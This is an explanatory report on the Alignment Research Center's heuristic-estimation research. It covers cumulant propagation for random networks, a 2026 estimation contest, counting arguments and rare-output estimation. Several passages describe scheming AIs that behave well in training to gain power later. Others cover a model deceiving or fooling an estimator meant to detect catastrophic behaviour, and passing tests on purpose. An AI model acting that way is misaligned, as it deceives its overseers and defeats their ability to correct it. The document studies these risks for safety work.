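The improvement is largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so the average output became the probability that a preactivation exceeds 3. They gave sampling about as much computation as cumulant propagation with K = 3, enough for 5,695 samples. If the true probability is well below 1 in 5,695, the samples will usually contain no such event, and guessing zero gives a smaller average error than sampling. Cumulant propagation still had a typical relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695, or around 2 in a million. It remained the best method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

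The third-order cumulants matter here because a slight departure from the normal distribution can greatly change the probability of an extreme value. Wu and colleagues also tried estimating only the mean and variance of the last preactivation from the samples and assuming a normal distribution. This worked better than counting events in the samples but worse than cumulant propagation. Adding a third-order cumulant estimated from the samples helped, but less than calculating it from the weights.

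### Particular networks and deep networks

The theorem is about the average squared error over random weights, so it does not guarantee a good estimate for every network. Someone who chose the weights deliberately could build in relationships like the one between X, Y and XY at an order the method ignores. Wu and colleagues leave such networks as an open problem. Training can also make particular high-order cumulants important.

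Depth is a problem even for random weights. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth could then multiply the error by 8 when K is 3 and by 16 when K is 4, while the error of sampling would not change. It is unknown whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the depth grows in proportion to the width, or when the width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

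In 2026, the Alignment Research Center opened a contest to improve on its methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that these methods "break down as the depth grows". Contestants had to estimate the average activations of random ReLU networks within a fixed computation budget. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with the Center, allowed any method, including sampling, although both organizers expected the best methods to use no sampling.

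That expectation was wrong for the first phase, which used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organizers increased the width to 1,024 and reduced the number of layers to 16 to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Submissions closed on 17 October.

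One first-phase team reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026) that it had wrongly believed its analytic method was beating sampling. The team had misread a table that listed the difference between its estimate and an average over samples, taking this difference for the error of sampling itself. When the team later ran plain sampling through the official scoring program, sampling did 4.4 times better than the analytic method.

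Many of the successful entries used pairs of opposite inputs, x and −x, spread evenly over all directions, instead of purely random inputs. In each pair, the first layer's preactivations cancel exactly, which removes one source of random error. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's summary written with the help of a language model, describes a proof that one such set of 66,048 inputs is almost optimal. By a measure based on infinitely wide networks, no other fixed set of that many positively weighted inputs could reduce the error by more than a tiny fraction of a percent. Large further improvements would therefore have to come from other changes, such as using the weights of the particular network.

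The same summary reports measurements by a contestant called Cipo that roughly support the conjecture about depth. The error grew like L^2.69 for K = 3 and L^4.13 for K = 4. Cipo's version of cumulant propagation kept only a few important combinations of fourth-order cumulants. At 32 layers, its error was 77% lower than that of the standard method with K = 3, but still about eight times that of sampling with a carefully designed set of inputs.

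The Center had also conjectured that, for any computation with random inputs, some mechanistic estimate of the average output does slightly better than random sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample. The counterexample does not refute the Center's weaker conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling.

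## Probabilistic explanations of trained networks

Random networks have no learned structure, so the estimates in the previous section could leave out a lot. An estimate of a trained network's behaviour has to account for the learned dependences between its parts. Missing a single dependence can make an estimate wrong, even for a circuit with three inputs.

### A circuit with one shared input

A Boolean circuit combines bits through simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The task is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random.

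The simplest method treats the inputs of every gate as independent. Christiano and colleagues try it on a small circuit that ends with the XOR of two AND gates. The circuit below gives the same numbers as theirs:

1. A first gate, D, outputs 1 if the first and third inputs differ. Its estimated probability of being 1 is 1/2.
2. One OR gate combines the first and second inputs, and another combines the second and third. Each has probability 3/4.
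3. Two AND gates each combine D with one of the OR gates. Each has probability 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8.
4. The output is the XOR of the AND gates. Its estimated probability is 3/8 · 5/8 + 5/8 · 3/8 = 30/64, or 47%.

The true probability is 2/8, since only 1,0,0 and 0,0,1 of the eight possible inputs give an output of 1. Each AND gate outputs 1 for 3/8 of the inputs, so the method makes no error until the last step, where it treats the two gates as independent even though both depend on D. Whenever D is 0, both gates output 0, so they agree more often than independent gates would. If we calculate the cases D = 0 and D = 1 separately, the estimate falls to 3/16, which is much closer to the true value.

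Christiano and colleagues themselves draw the parallel between this circuit, twin primes and SHA-256, applying the same presumption of independence to all three. They chose circuits as a simple setting in which to look for general rules, with neural networks as the eventual goal.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Without a valid proof, it provides no information about whether the statement is true. The heuristic estimator that Christiano and colleagues want would take a quantity X and a set of arguments about X, and always return a best guess that reflects all of the arguments. It needs a set because one argument may raise the estimate and another may lower it, whereas a single valid proof settles the question.

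They list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- A proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever the other arguments are.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- The order of the arguments does not matter, nor does repeating one.
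- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. Obvious candidates fail, such as taking the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint rule then gives 1/2 for each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The products always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

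An estimator also has to reject bad arguments, which is harder to specify. One could extend the Cramér model by letting an argument prove any property of the primes and then treating the primes as a random set with that property. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone could use this rule to reach any conclusion. They instead propose testing an estimator on a well-understood case such as twin primes, where some argument should bring the estimate to the accepted value and keep it close to that value, whatever misleading arguments anyone adds.

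In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues add that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the next argument can be expected to raise the estimate, the estimate should already be higher. One way to make this precise is to require that the errors average zero over some collection of problems and are uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. But the researchers prove that, for the average product of jointly normal variables, computing such an estimate as a linear combination of the predictors is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

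### True arguments that mislead

A valid argument can make an estimate worse. In the three-input circuit, accounting for D changed the estimate from 30/64 to 3/16. The two OR gates also share the second input, and accounting for that too lowers the estimate to 1/8, further from the true value of 1/4. The estimate becomes exact only after a third correction, which uses the fact that the first and third inputs are opposite whenever D is 1.

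Chance alone can make an estimate worse, but someone who selects the arguments can make it much worse. Suppose we are estimating the sum of a million numbers, each +1 or −1 with no visible pattern. The total will probably be within about 2,000 of zero. Someone who reveals only the +1s can raise the estimate to about 500,000 without saying anything false. Christiano and colleagues also describe infinite sums with a definite value for which such a person can push the estimate as high or as low as they like, however many terms are already known.

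Letting two sides argue does not solve the problem. Suppose 100 of 300 numbers are 2 and the other 200 are −1, so the total is 0. One debater reveals a 2 in each round and the other reveals a −1. After 100 rounds the estimate is 100, because each of the first debater's arguments moves it twice as far. The estimate returns to 0 only if the second debater then reveals the remaining 100 numbers. In a suitable infinite sum, neither debater ever runs out of numbers and the estimate grows forever.

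To correct for this, an estimator would need information about how someone chose the arguments, and the definition doesn't include that information. Christiano and colleagues think that only badly behaved quantities cause this problem. They write that it would "call into question the entire project" if ordinary quantities caused it too.

This resembles an attacker's search for inputs on which a hash function looks least random. But the attacker needs a weakness in the function, whereas someone who selects which arguments to present can mislead an estimator even about numbers that have no structure.

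### Probabilities below zero

Cumulant propagation, which the previous section applied to random networks, has five of the six properties but does not respect proofs. For example, it can estimate that the average of a square is negative.

Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is the covariance of Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. The method sets unknown covariances to 0. Its estimate of the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

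1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

The covariance of X and Z cannot be 0 here, because both are so closely related to Y that it must be at least 0.62. Christiano and colleagues suggest guessing 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a sensible estimate of 0.42.

They can make this repair for covariances with somewhat more computation, but for higher-order cumulants they know of no repair that avoids an exponential amount of it. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would discard the information that went into the estimate and break linearity. When they apply the method to Boolean circuits, the same weakness appears to produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

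An answer like this is at least recognizably wrong. The 30/64 in the first example was just as wrong, but it looked like an ordinary probability.

### What training changes

Cumulant propagation drops relationships among many neurons at once. This works for wide random networks because those relationships are usually small. Training selects weights for their effect on the output, which can make one of these relationships large.

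For example, suppose a network has learned to report whether an even number of ten random bits are 1. This is like the product of two coin flips in the previous section, except that the lowest-order cumulant linking the output to the inputs involves all ten bits. An estimate that uses only cumulants up to third order would treat the output as a coin flip unrelated to the inputs.

*Competing with sampling* (2025), an account of the Alignment Research Center's work that year, argues against expecting cumulant propagation to work even on a two-layer network with a random first layer and arbitrary second-layer weights, because the largest cumulants might be high-order ones. This is a theoretical argument about the worst possible weights, and it doesn't establish how badly the method would do on weights that ordinary training produces.

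ARC proposes recording the structure as training creates it. The network's calculation up to the last activation function is close to a polynomial in the inputs. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the polynomial's coefficients fit into an explanation of acceptable length, and ARC believes that a program could learn them alongside the weights. The estimator would then calculate the output's cumulants from the coefficients. In 2025, ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

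The Alignment Research Center compares its whole plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. The inductive step would have to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights.

Cryptanalysis provides an analogy, though ARC's argument does not depend on it. The probability of a differential characteristic can be correct on average over all keys but wrong for every individual key, and an attacker faces only one key. A developer likewise has one trained network, whose weights are far from a typical random draw.

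### Counting the networks that fit the data

Some researchers make predictions about a trained network without using its weights. They treat the network as a random draw from all the networks that fit the training data, and ask what most of those networks are like.

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith sets out the best-known argument of this type in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to do this, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. There are therefore "more" schemers among the possible AIs with high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

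Critics parody this argument by using it to conclude that training should produce networks that never generalize. A network that generalizes has to be right about new data, while one that has only memorized its training data can give any output on it, so far more possible networks memorize than generalize.

Ethan Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 problems that each add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training data has about 430 million digits. A function drawn at random from these would solve only about 5,000 of the remaining problems, or 0.005%, whereas in practice trained networks learn to add.

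A network can fit its training data and still fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by rewarding mistakes on held-out data during training. The networks were nearly perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Their weights were usually quite close to those that ordinary training produces, yet ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%.

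A defender of counting can reply that the parody counts functions when it should count settings of the weights, since many settings can produce the same function. Suppose programs are 100 bits long. A rule that uses only the first 20 bits and ignores the rest has 2^80 programs, while a rule that needs all 100 bits has only one. A random program is therefore far more likely to follow the first rule than the second, even though complicated rules are much more numerous. If weights work in a similar way, a count of settings correctly predicts that networks generalize.

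This reply saves counting arguments in general, but it makes the one about schemers harder to complete. Showing that schemers could have many different goals is no longer enough. One would have to compare the number of weight settings that produce schemers with the number that produce other well-behaved AIs, and consider which settings training is likely to reach, and nobody knows how to do this.

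The critics reject giving equal probability to every possibility, because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If we gave equal probability to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect it to be balanced on an edge or a corner nearly every time. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument: there seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

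The parody shows that counting functions can give a wildly wrong prediction. But a network that has only memorized its training data would fail tests on new data, while a schemer would pass them on purpose, so the success of trained networks on these tests is weak evidence about schemers.

### Estimating rare outputs

Developers would like to know how often a model will do something it never did in testing. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in small language models with one to four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often a model would pick a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely next one when given random inputs from a chosen distribution. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each estimation method could use about 65,000 runs of the model. Even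 a token with a probability of one in 100,000 turns up less than once, on average, in that many runs, so ordinary sampling usually gives an estimate of zero.

They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely and tests those more often. It then corrects for this. If it tests an input 1,000 times as often as the original distribution would, each result counts for only 1/1,000.
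- Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and fits a probability distribution to its internal values. One version splits the values just before the output into two parts and presumes that the parts are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,000 real runs into more than four billion imaginary ones.

Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. However, importance sampling can miss a rare output if its search never finds the inputs that cause it, and extrapolation assumes that extreme values follow the same pattern as common ones. In the dual attack on Kyber, the highest scores were much more common than predicted, which is a reason for caution about that assumption, though only by analogy.

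*Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, describes how the team then moved to simpler networks with random weights. That research led to the estimates of rare events described in the previous section, which Wu and colleagues made without running the network. They note that their method shares features with activation extrapolation. They hope that, with further work, the method could make training more efficient when rare events cause most of the loss.

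### The matching sampling principle

ARC uses an example to explain why knowing a network's structure should help in estimating the probability of a rare output. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Finding one by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

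The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If a common cause makes them all true together, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than under independence. In ARC's example, independence follows from the network's structure, so the estimator does not have to assume it.

ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that can do at least as well as sampling. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure. The explanation can be roughly as long as the list of weights. The estimator may use about as much computation as running the network m times, and its squared error must be no larger than that of sampling with m runs.

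In this form, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input that selects one of a huge number of questions about its behaviour. The estimator must do well on average over random questions, and the explanation is too short to list all the answers.

An explanation does not have to account for every detail of a circuit's behavior. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but its output depends only on the first ten, and it outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There may be no reason the figure is 49% rather than 50%. The explanation only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can then compute the figure by checking all 1,024 combinations.

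A stronger version of the principle requires a way to find the explanation. A second program would monitor the training and build the explanation in about the time that training takes. This could double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

The evidence so far comes from random problems. ARC has developed methods that compete with sampling for random networks and for problems involving averages of random products, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. The matching sampling principle is the weaker conjecture that the December 2026 counterexample did not refute.

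### Pieces that cannot conspire

In 2026, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center described its updated plans. The Center wants to estimate how often a model behaves catastrophically, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The model must not be able to fool the estimator, so Winer wants to break the model's computation into pieces that "can't conspire against you".

Examining one neuron at a time would not achieve this, because deception could arise from the way neurons work together even though no single neuron can be deceptive. Winer therefore wants pieces that are both simple and independent of one another. Many of the Center's methods add up terms that, as far as anyone can tell, are uncorrelated, but this is again a presumption of independence and could be wrong.

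Winer's answer relies on the no-coincidence principle and the Center's bet that whenever an estimate fails, a better argument exists. Winer lists three possible surprises together: twin primes that run out, a random reversible circuit that leaves every input unchanged, and a neural network whose behaviour is many standard deviations from the estimate. So the Center itself is again making the comparison between primes and networks.

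It is still unclear what form the better arguments would take for a trained network. AlphaZero, an AI that learned board games by playing against itself, illustrates the difficulty. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, so a very short program describes it completely, but that program has to repeat the whole training. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. He calls many of these ideas "half-baked" and writes that the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

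If someone used cryptography to disguise a network, its finished weights might reveal nothing about its structure. This possibility is the Center's main reason for watching the training itself.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, describes its plan as two bets in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely given the record of mathematics and physics. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He gives this less than an even chance.

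His evidence for the first bet comes mainly from objects that nobody optimized. Winer draws a related distinction between a model's inputs and the model itself. The Center is willing to learn about the inputs by sampling them, because nature has not optimized them to fool anyone, while training may have optimized the model to look good. The history of number theory may therefore be a poor guide to how easily anyone will find the structure in a trained network.

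### Objections from a former researcher

A researcher who worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025 left doubting that its plan could succeed. One objection is that mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for centuries without creating a formal language for them, and that creating one would revolutionize mathematics. Most of the other objections concern what an explanation of a network should include.

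If someone types "Barack", a language model continues with "Obama". Nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president, so any explanation of the model's output has to include this as an assumed fact about the training data. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" can also be assumed as a fact about the data, the explanation is useless for detecting deception. It is hard to say which facts should be allowed as assumptions.

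An explanation could also go too deep. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A program rewarded for finding deeper explanations might use up its computation rediscovering gravity before it reached anything relevant to deception.

Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, answered that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A network memorizes that "Obama" follows "Barack" but learns a general rule about falling objects. Nobody has to tell it which facts to memorize and which to generalize, because training lowers a single measure of error. Xu hopes that a suitable measure for explanations would work the same way. The former researcher replied that such a measure would also have to ensure that the program always explains scheming, even when scheming doesn't affect the model's performance, without wasting effort on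 other things that don't affect it either.

Hilton agreed that the plan is extremely ambitious. After further discussion, he also accepted that no realistic application could avoid the question of which facts to take from the data. But he thought a formal framework for heuristic arguments that worked on neural networks would probably be useful even if the original plan failed.

Christiano's 2026 answer changes the Center's plan, which is now to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. In chess, for example, an explanation should predict how much less often a model wins after losing its queen, more accurately than someone could by playing the same amount of chess. Only facts about the outside world would come from data, and the explanation should use the simplest facts that are enough. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about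 as complicated as the model itself, so the good behaviour should preferably be derived from simpler facts.

This gives a clearer rule for what needs an explanation, and Christiano thinks it removes most of the problem of deciding what to explain first. He acknowledges that the Center still has to decide which facts about the world to include. The Center also has not yet shown that the rule works on a trained network.

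The Center's test cases include AlgZoo, its collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One of these networks has 432 parameters. Christiano wrote in 2026 that the Center could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". He estimates a 10% chance that the Center will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks the Center has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
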